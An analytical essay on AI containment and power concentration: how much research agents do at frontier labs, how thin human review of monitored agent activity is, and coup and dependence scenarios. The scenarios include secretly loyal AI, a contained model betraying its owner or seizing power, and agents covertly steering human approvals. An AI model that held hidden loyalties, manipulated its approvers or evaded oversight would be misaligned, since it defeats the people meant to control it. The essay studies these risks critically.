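Most of the work that could produce a lasting lead never reaches customers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, collects what developers have disclosed about this work. It uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research from people to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The report divides this process into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions.

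Agents already do much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. OpenAI also ran around 10,000 agents together for 88 hours to produce a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

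AI also does most of the reviewing. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two of every thousand records, the total must be 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read about one in every one or two million. The oversight may still be adequate if the automated monitors catch most of what matters, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers perform when the monitors miss something.

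People still make most of the important decisions. Anthropic estimates that AI "leads" 26% of its research work, up from less than 1% in February. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, this means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the results. The report also describes decision-making as the least advanced part of the handoff, with people still deciding whether to take the most consequential steps. Its executive summary concludes from Anthropic's estimate that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment, but the rest of the report doesn't support that conclusion.

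Human approval may become harder to defend as it becomes more expensive. Anthropic found that Claude's working sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. If a company removes a share f of that waiting, a session runs

1 / (1 − 0.8 × f)

times as fast. Removing half of the waiting makes it 1.7 times as fast, and removing all of it makes it 5 times as fast, so the second half is worth much more than the first. A company that kept human approvals as part of containment would therefore give up more and more speed compared with a rival that had dropped them. The formula exaggerates the loss for a whole company, since one employee can run many sessions at once and the agents also need chips.

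Approval may also be less meaningful than it appears. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. If agents sway executives in the same way when they approve research, a lead built by untrusted agents could give those executives less control than their titles suggest.

All these figures come from the companies, which choose what to disclose and how to measure it. The figures are good evidence that AI does a great deal of research at these companies, but they don't show how much it speeds up the research or how much of its work depends on containment.

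### Whether employees can act as a check

Employees are often the only people who know what a developer's internal models can do, so they might warn outsiders about a dangerous lead or stop cooperating with executives who misused it. In July, 1,386 employees in many positions at frontier AI companies signed an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing a public statement with others is very different from reporting a specific danger alone.

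A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult the second can be. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers rejected this account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

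It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. If OpenAI is right, employees who deal with evaluators can lose their jobs for breaking confidentiality rules that the company writes and enforces. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished employees for helping outside evaluators do their job. Either way, cautious colleagues would probably share less with evaluators afterwards. But the dismissals quickly became public, and METR published its findings on OpenAI's monitoring less than two weeks later.

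The number of potential witnesses could also fall as agents take over more research. A secret project that once needed a hundred researchers might need only five people to direct the agents, and executives could choose people they trusted.

### How much of the gain developers kept

Step 2 of the argument holds that the developer keeps most of the gain from its model, but the public cases suggest that this advantage doesn't last long. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on one important test after 80 days, and government limits on the new models lasted for weeks. In the earlier worked example, a developer that was the only one able to contain its model gained 2.4 months of ordinary research on its rival each month. At that rate, 80 days would be worth about 6.3 months of ordinary research, but only if the rival shelved its own model. OpenAI kept advancing during that time, so Anthropic's actual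 gain was probably much smaller.

Prices also fell. In April Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for use beyond the free credits. Mythos 5.2, a better model, started at $8 and $40 in November, 68% less. Cheaper computing may explain some of this, but a company with secure market power would have had less reason to pass the savings on. Customers had also had a cheaper alternative since the summer in GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 and $30.

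These comparisons cover models that the developers had announced, but OpenAI's long-running model was doing valuable research before customers could use anything like it. No public evidence shows how long that advantage lasted, or whether rivals had similar models at the time. OpenAI did publish an outline of how it had made the model safe enough to use again, which gave rivals a starting point for doing the same. The case is therefore stronger evidence that containment can produce exclusive use than a lasting lead.

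### What the government could reach

The government clearly had the power to stop a release. It got two of the world's best models withdrawn within hours and delayed a third with only a request. Step 5 says that no outside body can detect or stop a growing lead in time, but these events do not fit the claim that governments are always too slow.

But the problem was easier to detect than it would be with an internal model. The Commerce Department acted on Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon could use the model and reported what they found. The published evidence about internal work is also incomplete. METR's study of progress inside Anthropic is heavily redacted and, as Pistillo and colleagues note, lacks a planned check on how much computing power went to safety.

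The government's measures also dealt mainly with customers. The rule about Anthropic's foreign employees did affect internal use, but only for those employees, and the limits on GPT-5.6 still let OpenAI use the model for its own research. Such restrictions can strengthen step 2. If officials delay a release by three months but don't restrict internal use, the developer has three more months with a model that nobody else can use.

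Officials who approve customers one at a time also gain considerable power. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the government treats developers equally, and Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration make unequal treatment a reasonable concern. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for a legal power to block dangerous models, limited to four kinds of risk and with protections against political favouritism. One of the four is automated AI research, where a contained model would be most valuable. But his proposed power covers only deployment, so a developer could still use such a model internally unless the law counted internal use as deployment.

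## Scenarios and expert judgement on turning a lead into political power

A developer that uses a contained model only for its own research may gain a long capability lead, but it still has no police, courts or army. Step 4 of the argument is that the lead nevertheless becomes lasting market or political power. No AI company has taken political control of a country, so writers who examine this step rely on scenarios, historical comparisons and expert opinion. Most of them assume the AI does what its owner wants. A contained model may not, which rules out some, but not all, of the routes to power they describe.

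### Three risk factors for a coup

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes these routes in the most detail. It concerns AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. The report identifies three risk factors that could let a plotter act without relying on other people, who can refuse to shoot, delay orders or warn outsiders.

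One risk is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leader. In one of the report's examples, an army replaces soldiers with robots during an international crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. In another, a company's managers reject extra ethical limits on an AI that works as an engineer because the limits would reduce its productivity.

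AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create such systems, because AI systems loyal to the executive could pass that loyalty on to the models they help build. Some of those models might eventually run military equipment.

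The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. If everybody had equally good AI, different groups could keep each other in check. The report predicts that access will narrow as fewer companies can afford to compete and as AI replaces the researchers who now use the best models every day.

Coup plotters wouldn't need to control every soldier or robot. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson explains that few soldiers want to fight on the losing side, so plotters mainly have to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded. He thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

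### What a distrusted model could contribute

A loyal workforce requires an aligned model, or at least one its owner believes to be aligned. Davidson told AXRP that a president who knew an AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army. If the president wrongly trusted it, the coup might still succeed, but the AI could later take power for itself. The owner of an untrusted model, who knows about this danger, could require a person to approve everything the robots did, but then she would again depend on people who might refuse.

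A contained model couldn't safely run a surveillance system, but it could do office work that trusted staff would check, such as sorting intercepted messages or drafting propaganda. A government could therefore automate part of its repression with AI that had no loyalty to it.

Hidden loyalties are much harder to create with an untrusted model, because the plotter has to be sure whom the AI serves. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that this might deter the head of an AI company. She already has a comfortable life, and even if she were 95% confident that her secretly loyal AI had no hidden aims of its own, she would face a one in 20 chance of handing it power.

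To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose she values losing everything at 0, her present life at 90 and ruling the country at 100. She should attempt a coup only if it has more than a 90% chance of success. If there is a 5% chance that the AI will betray her, the rest of the plan must work with a probability of at least

0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 95%

If the chance of betrayal is 20%, no plan that depends on the AI's loyalty is worth trying, though a more reckless person would accept a higher risk.

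Davidson replied that the company might have good evidence that its AI was loyal, including tests more sophisticated than any outsider's. He agreed that companies worried about misalignment would hesitate to put their AI into the armed forces as quickly as a plotter would want. But a developer with an untrusted model lacks good evidence of its loyalty, so Filan's objection is stronger for contained models. The developer could use the contained model to help build a loyal successor, but would then have to establish whether the successor was loyal to the developer or to the model that had helped build it.

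Exclusive access is the risk factor that works best with containment, because people can inspect the weapon designs, political plans and profitable software a contained model produces before using them. Political plans are the hardest to check, since a bad one may look sensible until it fails. Exclusive access also seems the least sufficient risk factor on its own. Davidson doubts that it would be enough for a head of state to stage a coup, and thinks its most obvious use would be to get advice on putting loyal AI into the government and army.

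Employees and shareholders might also object to a coup. A chief executive with a fully loyal AI workforce could dismiss anyone who disagreed, but one with a contained AI workforce would still need people to maintain the limits and investigate alarms. These people would see much of what the model was doing, and some might refuse to help. The protection they provide depends on how many there are. At Anthropic, automated monitors already do nearly all the reviewing, so a small group of willing employees might be enough to do the rest.

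### Weapons, factories and the state's monopoly on force

Most of the coup report's military scenarios require the state to first put AI in charge of its weapons. The exception is a secret military build-up. In the Forethought version, a company automates its research, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital.

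One objection is that physical production is slow and hard to hide, since factories need land, electricity, machine tools and suppliers, and a government has years to notice them. The report accepts that anyone who tried to build a private army today would be found out long before it was a threat. But it argues that one AI project could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could then do the manufacturing without human witnesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a leading company could buy up minerals, semiconductor materials and sites for power stations before others recognised their importance.

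The reply is more convincing about design than about construction. Suppose a new weapon takes 4 years to design and 6 years to test and manufacture. If AI makes design 100 times as fast, the project takes

4/100 + 6 = 6.04 years

instead of 10. Shortening it much further requires faster factories. A contained model would be a poor choice for running them, because it would have to control large numbers of machines with little supervision. It could still design better machines for people or simpler robots to operate, so containment would slow the build-up without making it impossible.

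Davidson himself gave AXRP several reasons why a company would struggle to stage a coup. A modern army would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and it might be very hard to make them all answer to one company. Military contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign infiltration. A new test might also expose a hidden loyalty years after the company had built it into a system.

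A head of state would have fewer of these problems, since he could openly claim that military AI should obey its commander-in-chief. Amadori and colleagues also note that a country that won an AI race might not remain stable, because whoever controlled the winning system could overthrow the existing authorities in a "snap coup". A developer's lead might therefore give power to a president who took over the project and either made the company's executives work for him or imprisoned them.

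Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons. He suggests this is because the buyers' soldiers have to operate them, and because armies buy from several suppliers, who would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one AI company dominated, it could act without other suppliers. But if the company's model is contained and only designs the weapons, human soldiers still have to use them.

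### Dependence on one company for defence

Ajeya Cotra describes how a company could gain power over a state without attacking it. In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she argues that societies will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already need it to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Auditors may need it to detect AI-enabled fraud, and the police may need it to stop small armed drones.

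As long as several companies have equally good models, a government can use one company's AI to defend against another's. Cotra worries that this could change quickly once AI does most AI research. A company that started a few months ahead might soon have a model so much better than the rest that nothing else could defend against it. She writes that if that company were Anthropic, people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection against Claude.

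If the company sold this AI to the government but kept it loyal to the chief executive, double agents would in effect run the state. The company could also keep the AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American armed forces.

Critics can object that rivals will catch up. Cotra accepts that the leading companies are close together, but argues that a feedback loop would turn a lead of a few months into a much larger gap in capability. The size of that gap depends on the returns to software research. Under the earlier assumptions, a five-week lead would leave the leader's software about 8 times as efficient as its rival's after ten doublings if the returns were 2, but only about 1.2 times as efficient if they were 1.07. Her argument therefore holds only if the feedback loop is strong or the lead is much longer than the public models of late 2026 suggest. Even close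 competition might not fully protect the state. An opinion piece in ThePrint argues that if no company gains a monopoly, the companies will compete for power with the state as well as with each other.

States also control things that an AI company needs. A court can freeze its bank accounts, the police can enter its offices, and the government can cut off its electricity or its supply of chips. These powers work well against a company whose products are useful but not essential to the country. They are less effective if the company's AI protects the banks, hospitals and army, because cutting off the company's electricity would leave them open to attack. The government could still do it, but might wait too long because of that risk.

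A company could also use its influence to stop the government from acting. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that AI companies may use their own systems to turn public opinion in favour of continued development, and cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. Ian Bremmer argues in GZERO Media that European laws and American antitrust suits have not changed who sets the rules of the digital world, and that no government can move fast enough to restrain AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's best models withdrawn within hours, which counts against his claim about speed, although the country didn't yet depend on those models for its defence.

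Containment limits what Cotra's company could offer. A contained model can find flaws in software and suggest repairs, which engineers can test before installing. It would be much harder to use one to intercept drones, because there is no time to check each decision. The company also couldn't count on a contained model to betray the government on its behalf, as it could with a loyal one.

Containment could also increase a government's dependence on the developer. A government that takes over an aligned model may be able to run it on its own computers. To use an untrusted model safely, it would also need the monitoring systems and the people who know how to operate them. If only one company had these, the government would have to keep paying it, take over the whole operation or do without the model.

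Project Glasswing was a small example of dependence on one company, since Anthropic decided which defenders could use its best tool for finding flaws. It also supports the objection that rivals catch up, because OpenAI soon matched the tool on one important test.

### Wealth and influence without a coup

80,000 Hours presents a longer scenario in which nobody has to use force. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, builds a model that can do AI research as well as people. Rivals follow within months, and the US government, afraid of China, combines all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

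By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex and another company 60% of the computing power for American AI, but he drops the idea when the council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse. Apex's systems are quietly favouring the company, and less advanced models can't detect it. By 2035 the executives could seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because its members see only the information that the executives' systems let through.

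The biased advisers in this scenario would have to be loyal to Apex, but a contained model might give advice that served its own aims instead. The company's wealth doesn't depend on loyalty in the same way. 80,000 Hours argues that governments look after their citizens partly because healthy, contented workers pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to listen to voters, whatever the aims of the AI that earned the money.

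In a more extreme case, a company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company earned 1% of world output, more than any does today, and then grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. It would take

ln(99) / ln(1.50/1.03) ≈ 12 years

to equal everyone else combined, and about 24 years to reach 99% of the total. During all that time it would have to keep its monopoly and avoid taxes or regulation heavy enough to slow it down. A lead of a few months in AI research is clearly a long way from this, unless the company can use it to prevent anyone from catching up.

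80,000 Hours gives several reasons to doubt its own argument. AI might never become very good at persuasion or at AI research, or the feedback loop might be weak. Voters, journalists and officials would fight to keep their power if they understood what was happening, and existing laws might be enough to spread the gains. Concentrated power could also have benefits, since a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety. Attempts to prevent concentration could backfire by alerting ambitious people to the possibility of seizing power or by strengthening the officials who supervise the companies.

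80,000 Hours argues that there are ways to reduce the pressure to neglect safety other than having a sole developer, and that the struggle to become the sole developer might itself be dangerous. It also warns that the people best placed to resist a concentration of power may not understand events in time, especially if the AI they consult is biased. It calls its analysis exploratory and says the experts it spoke to disagree about whether force, wealth or interference with public understanding matters most.

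A scenario like Apex's helps identify the decisions that an outcome depends on. For example, if the council had bought its advisers from two competing companies, the bias would have been easier to notice. But a scenario doesn't show how likely the outcome is, and each added detail makes the story less likely to happen exactly as told, even though it makes it easier to picture. The two main analyses also aren't independent confirmation of each other, because Rose Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote the coup report with two other people.

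### The East India Company

The most common historical comparison is with the British East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India. StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* describes Allison Stanger's essay "The AI Raj", which uses the company as a warning about AI firms. Common Dreams reports a similar argument by the historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the company. At its peak the company had more than 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army. About 40% of members of Parliament owned its shares, and one in 20 sat on its board.

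These figures show how a company can weaken the institution that is supposed to control it, and a state may tolerate this for a long time. Britain chartered the East India Company in 1600 but took over its Indian possessions only in 1858, after a bloody rebellion had convinced the government that Britain could lose its most valuable colony because of the company's greed. The Crown also took over the company's army, and the company closed within two decades. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", though he thinks today's governments lack the courage to do so.

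The comparison fails in important ways. AI companies have no armies, as Dalrymple acknowledges, although in 2025 the US Army commissioned technology executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as reserve officers. The East India Company got its monopoly from the state. English and Dutch trading companies conquered territory under government charters, and their governments took a significant share of the profits, according to Fair Observer. The East India Company used its army mainly against people overseas who had no vote in Britain. Its history is therefore better evidence that a state may share power with a useful company than that a company can overthrow its own state.

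The East India Company's soldiers could change employers in 1858 because they needed pay and would take orders from the Crown. An AI workforce loyal to a company's chief executive might refuse to switch. A contained AI workforce would have no loyalty to the company, so a government that took over the computers, the monitoring systems and enough of the staff could probably keep using it. Containment would then make nationalisation easier than it would be with a loyal AI, provided the government acted while it still could.

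Davidson told AXRP about an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in one of Central America's "banana republics" to protect its business. The company was rich, the state was poor and weak, and the company worked through local soldiers. A leading AI company might have similar influence over a small country that relied on its services, long before it could threaten the United States or China.

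### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared expert opinion on 24 kinds of AI risk, including the concentration of power. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries taking part and 214 completing all three. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work experience or three substantial publications. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

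For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming sensible, affordable precautions. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a permanent slide into authoritarian rule. Power centralisation had the fourth-highest average severity of the 24 risks.

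| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as before | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The differences in average severity are too small for the exact ranking to matter. On average, experts thought precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the chance from power centralisation by only about two fifths. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to gain from it.

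Saeri and colleagues asked all 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns, and 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%. This result is useful because experts could choose risks outside their own field. Only 80 had claimed expertise in power centralisation, and they may worry about it more than others do.

The study defined power centralisation broadly, as AI increasing inequality by concentrating power and resources in certain groups. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a coup. An expert could have counted huge financial losses as a catastrophe of this kind, even with every elected government still in office. The experts also disagreed widely about catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks like this one that have no historical record. The 95% confidence interval for the average, 12.1% to 24.8%, measures uncertainty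 about the experts' average opinion, which could itself be wrong.

Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a proven record of forecasting. They also did not ask about containment. The results show that many people who study AI risk take concentrated power seriously, but we can't infer from them whether a developer with a contained model is more likely to gain political control than one with an aligned model, or how much more likely.

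Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expressed a similar fear in January, when he warned that powerful AI could help authoritarians create "a global totalitarian dictatorship" (The Irish Times, 2026). His position gives him unusual knowledge of the technology but also a commercial interest in persuading people of its importance.

In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey, the main concerns of 350 experts included regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. They feared that AI companies would gain power over governments this way. To do so, a company needs money, useful expertise and access to officials. A contained model could help it get all three, even if the model weren't loyal to anyone.

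## Competition law and a developer that keeps its model to itself

Governments have used competition law against powerful private firms for more than a century. American competition law would do very little to stop a developer's lead from becoming lasting market power if the developer gained that lead by containing a model well and never selling it. European law would do somewhat more, mainly once the developer has begun to share the model or sell products based on it.

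### What American law forbids a single firm to do

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on monopolies, makes it illegal to "monopolize" a market or attempt to do so. Merely having a monopoly is legal. In *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), the Supreme Court held that monopolization requires both monopoly power in a relevant market and "the willful acquisition or maintenance of that power", as opposed to growth from a better product, business skill or historical accident. The Court repeated this rule in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) (*Trinko*), the leading modern decision on firms that refuse to help their rivals. It added that charging monopoly prices is also lawful, because the prospect of doing so for a while encourages people to take risks and innovate.

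No frontier developer clearly has monopoly power. In the 1945 decision on the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, doubted that 60% or 64% was, and was certain that 33% was not. Anthropic's 55% of business spending on model APIs in September 2026 is just below the shares he doubted were enough. Courts also consider how easily rivals could win the customers back. According to the OECD, the number of developers whose models offer the best quality for their price rose from two to eight in three years, and each model keeps that position for only a few months.

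Even if one developer reached a 90% market share, a lead won by better containment would look lawful. Suppose two developers have equally capable untrusted models. One spends years building good limits and monitoring, uses its model for research and overtakes the other, which has shelved its own. The leader has succeeded through skill, which is lawful under *Grinnell*, and has not stopped its rival from doing anything. Judges would also be reluctant to punish a company for investing in safety.

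The developer could still break competition law in how it protects its lead. If most of the industry bought monitoring tools from one supplier, and a dominant developer paid that supplier to serve nobody else, rivals would have a much better case. But their case would be against the contract, so the developer could keep using its contained model after a court struck the contract down.

### When a firm must deal with its rivals

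A rival that has fallen behind might instead ask to use the leader's internal model. American firms are generally free to choose whom they deal with, and the Supreme Court defends this freedom on practical grounds. A firm that has to share its advantages has less reason to invest in them. Judges would have to set prices and terms, which they do badly, and competitors who have to negotiate with each other may collude.

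The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It repeatedly demanded a larger share of the proceeds and then cancelled the ticket. The smaller company in effect offered to buy the larger company's tickets at full retail price, but the larger company refused. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because the jury could reasonably have concluded that it gave up short-term profit to hurt a competitor.

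*Trinko* shows how narrow this exception is. A 1996 statute required Verizon to share parts of its local telephone network with other companies, and Verizon filled their orders badly. A New York law firm that was a customer of one of them, AT&T, sued under section 2 and lost. Verizon had never cooperated voluntarily, so its poor service didn't end a voluntary arrangement, as the refusal in *Aspen* had. It also received only a regulated, cost-based price, which gave it an ordinary reason to be reluctant. The Supreme Court gave even more weight to the fact that Verizon didn't sell these services to the public and that they existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon".

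That fairly describes a model used only inside its developer. The developer has no earlier partnership to end, no retail price at which it could refuse to sell, and no customer who already gets what the rival wants.

In discussing the chipmaker Nvidia, the competition policy publication ProMarket explains that the same rules now require a plaintiff to show that the monopolist gave up profitable business for no reason except to harm competitors. This is very hard to prove when a developer makes heavy use of its own model. Suppose a developer could earn $1 billion a year by renting the model to a rival, but the same computing power is worth $3 billion a year in its own research. Refusing the rival leaves the developer $2 billion a year better off, before anyone considers the harm to competition. The plaintiff would have a stronger argument if the developer left chips idle instead of renting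 them out, but frontier developers are usually short of chips.

A rival has one good reply to *Trinko*, which is that no American agency supervises access to frontier AI models the way two regulators supervised Verizon. Those regulators had penalised Verizon and made it report on its service, and the Supreme Court thought a lawsuit would add little. The Court also said that competition law does more good where no regulator does this job, so judges might be less cautious with an AI developer. But they would still have to deal with the facts that counted most against the law firm, which were that Verizon had never cooperated with its rivals voluntarily and wasn't already selling what they wanted.

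### The essential facilities test

Some lower courts have recognised another route, for cases in which a monopolist controls something that its competitors cannot do without. The best-known example is the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), an appeal by AT&T against a judgment of $1.8 billion. MCI needed connections to AT&T's local network to offer its own telephone services. According to Stanford University's *The AT&T Breakup*, the court required four elements:

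1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor its use.
4. It is feasible to provide access.

A developer that refuses everyone access to its model clearly meets the requirement of denial. The requirement that rivals be unable to duplicate the model is much harder to meet. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* describes AI models as the essential infrastructure of this century, but in the sense that many companies need some frontier model. A plaintiff would have to prove that it needed this particular model and couldn't build its own, which would be difficult while rivals keep matching each other's public models within weeks or months. If a strong feedback loop made the leader's model impossible to match, that would satisfy the requirement,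 but by then a court order might come too late to restore competition.

Access is possible in principle, since Anthropic let dozens of outside organisations use Mythos Preview under restrictions. But to contain an untrusted model while a rival used it, the developer would have to monitor the model's work for the rival, and so would see the rival's research. The rival could run the model on its own computers instead, but then it would receive the model's parameters and need an equally good containment system. Either arrangement would require detailed rules and somebody to enforce them. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court warned judges against imposing duties that would require them to act as day-to-day regulators.

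The court has also neither accepted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine, but it noted that the doctrine serves no purpose where a government agency can already compel sharing. This makes it hard for a rival to win access in court. If a regulator can order access, the court has no need to, and if none can, the court may doubt its own ability to supervise the order.

### Whether an unsold model belongs to any market

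Monopoly power is power in a market, and an internal model has no buyers, price or market share. A plaintiff could focus instead on what the model helps to produce. Suppose the developer used it to design better AI models for sale and gained 90% of the business market. The plaintiff could define that market and measure the developer's share without pricing the internal model. But the developer would have won its customers with a better product, so the plaintiff would still need to show unlawful conduct.

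European courts have been more flexible about the market for the withheld asset itself. In *IMS Health* (2004), a case about a copyrighted way of organising pharmaceutical sales data, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that this market could be potential or even hypothetical. A European claim would therefore not fail just because the developer had never sold access to its model.

### Whether safety justifies a refusal

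A developer would probably answer that an untrusted model is too dangerous to share. Courts accept a business reason if they find it genuine, and some versions of the *MCI* test explicitly require them to consider whether the monopolist had one. In *Otter Tail* (1973), an electricity company refused to carry power to towns that wanted to run their own supply, saying it needed its lines for its own customers. According to a 2008 U.S. Department of Justice report, later withdrawn, the Supreme Court found no engineering obstacle and concluded that the company was simply protecting its monopoly.

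Containment both supports and weakens the safety defence. The developer can point to records of what the model has tried to do, and can explain that its own precautions would not protect a rival's systems. It can consistently use the model while refusing to share it, because a model may be safe enough to use under strict limits and still be unsafe to hand over. But successful containment also shows that somebody can use the model safely, so a rival with equally good safeguards could reasonably ask why it should not have access too.

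A dispute over Google's Android system shows how a competition authority might respond to a developer that cites safety as a reason to keep its model to itself. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to let rival AI assistants use features of Android phones, including voice activation and the ability to act inside other apps. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Google warned of a security catastrophe if outside apps received such deep permissions. The warning evidently didn't persuade the Commission that Google should be allowed to keep the assistants out. But an untrusted model would be more dangerous than a voice assistant from a known company, so the case doesn't show that the Commission would dismiss a developer's fears about one.

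To use the defence, a developer would also have to produce evidence. Lawsuits can expose internal documents, so a rival's claim might reveal a powerful model or a series of sabotage attempts even if the rival lost, which would help with step 5 of the argument. But a court can reject a weak claim before the parties exchange documents, and the trial court in *Trinko* dismissed the case on the complaint alone.

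### A developer that competes with its own customers

Legal trouble is more likely when a developer sells one model to other companies and then enters their markets. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes several disputes of this kind. In April 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, whose coding app ran on Anthropic's models, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. In August Anthropic cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before launching GPT-5. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", and Google and OpenAI forbid using their services or outputs to develop competing models.

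Windsurf's situation was much closer to *Aspen Skiing* than a request for an internal model would be. Anthropic had dealt with the company voluntarily, was still selling the same product to others, and was promoting its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the same customers. Still, Windsurf could buy from OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic wasn't a monopolist. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said at the time that selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd, which is a fairly ordinary commercial reason to refuse. Brookings concludes that a refusal can cripple a company only if it has no alternative, and that cheap open-weight models from China currently provide one even if every American developer refuses.

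(Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, some of which compete with Anthropic, and says that they did not influence the article.)

A developer with an internal model could compete against its customers without cutting off their access to its public one. It could sell the public model to a coding company while using a better internal model to write its own coding product. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was 9 to 12 weeks ahead of its best public one. A customer that relied on the public model would get everything it had paid for and might still lose to a product built with the newer model. Containment wouldn't prevent this, because staff could inspect the finished software before selling it.

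American law probably allows a developer to keep a model to itself and use it to build better products. Lawyers call it "leveraging" when a company uses a monopoly in one market to gain an advantage in another. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said that a leveraging claim requires anticompetitive conduct and a "dangerous probability" of monopolising the second market. Building a better product with a private tool is not anticompetitive in itself. A dominant developer would take a bigger legal risk if it deliberately slowed down its rivals' access to the public model, or sold that model only to customers who also bought its coding tool.

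Companies can also favour their own products through distribution. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026), which analyses assistants that shop, book and write for users, reports that Google's assistant is connected to 29 of Google's products and Microsoft's to 18 of its own. A developer without a phone operating system or an office suite may struggle to compete, however good its model is. Gahntz likewise expects large technology companies to squeeze application developers if they expand into those developers' markets. Customers and rivals can see these products, so they can complain about such conflicts in a way they cannot about a secret research model.

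### Article 102 and refused access in Europe

Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. Dominance is usually easier to prove than monopoly power is in the United States, and dominant firms have a "special responsibility" to compete fairly. But European law also protects firms that win by offering something better, and a lead gained through containment would not be an abuse in itself.

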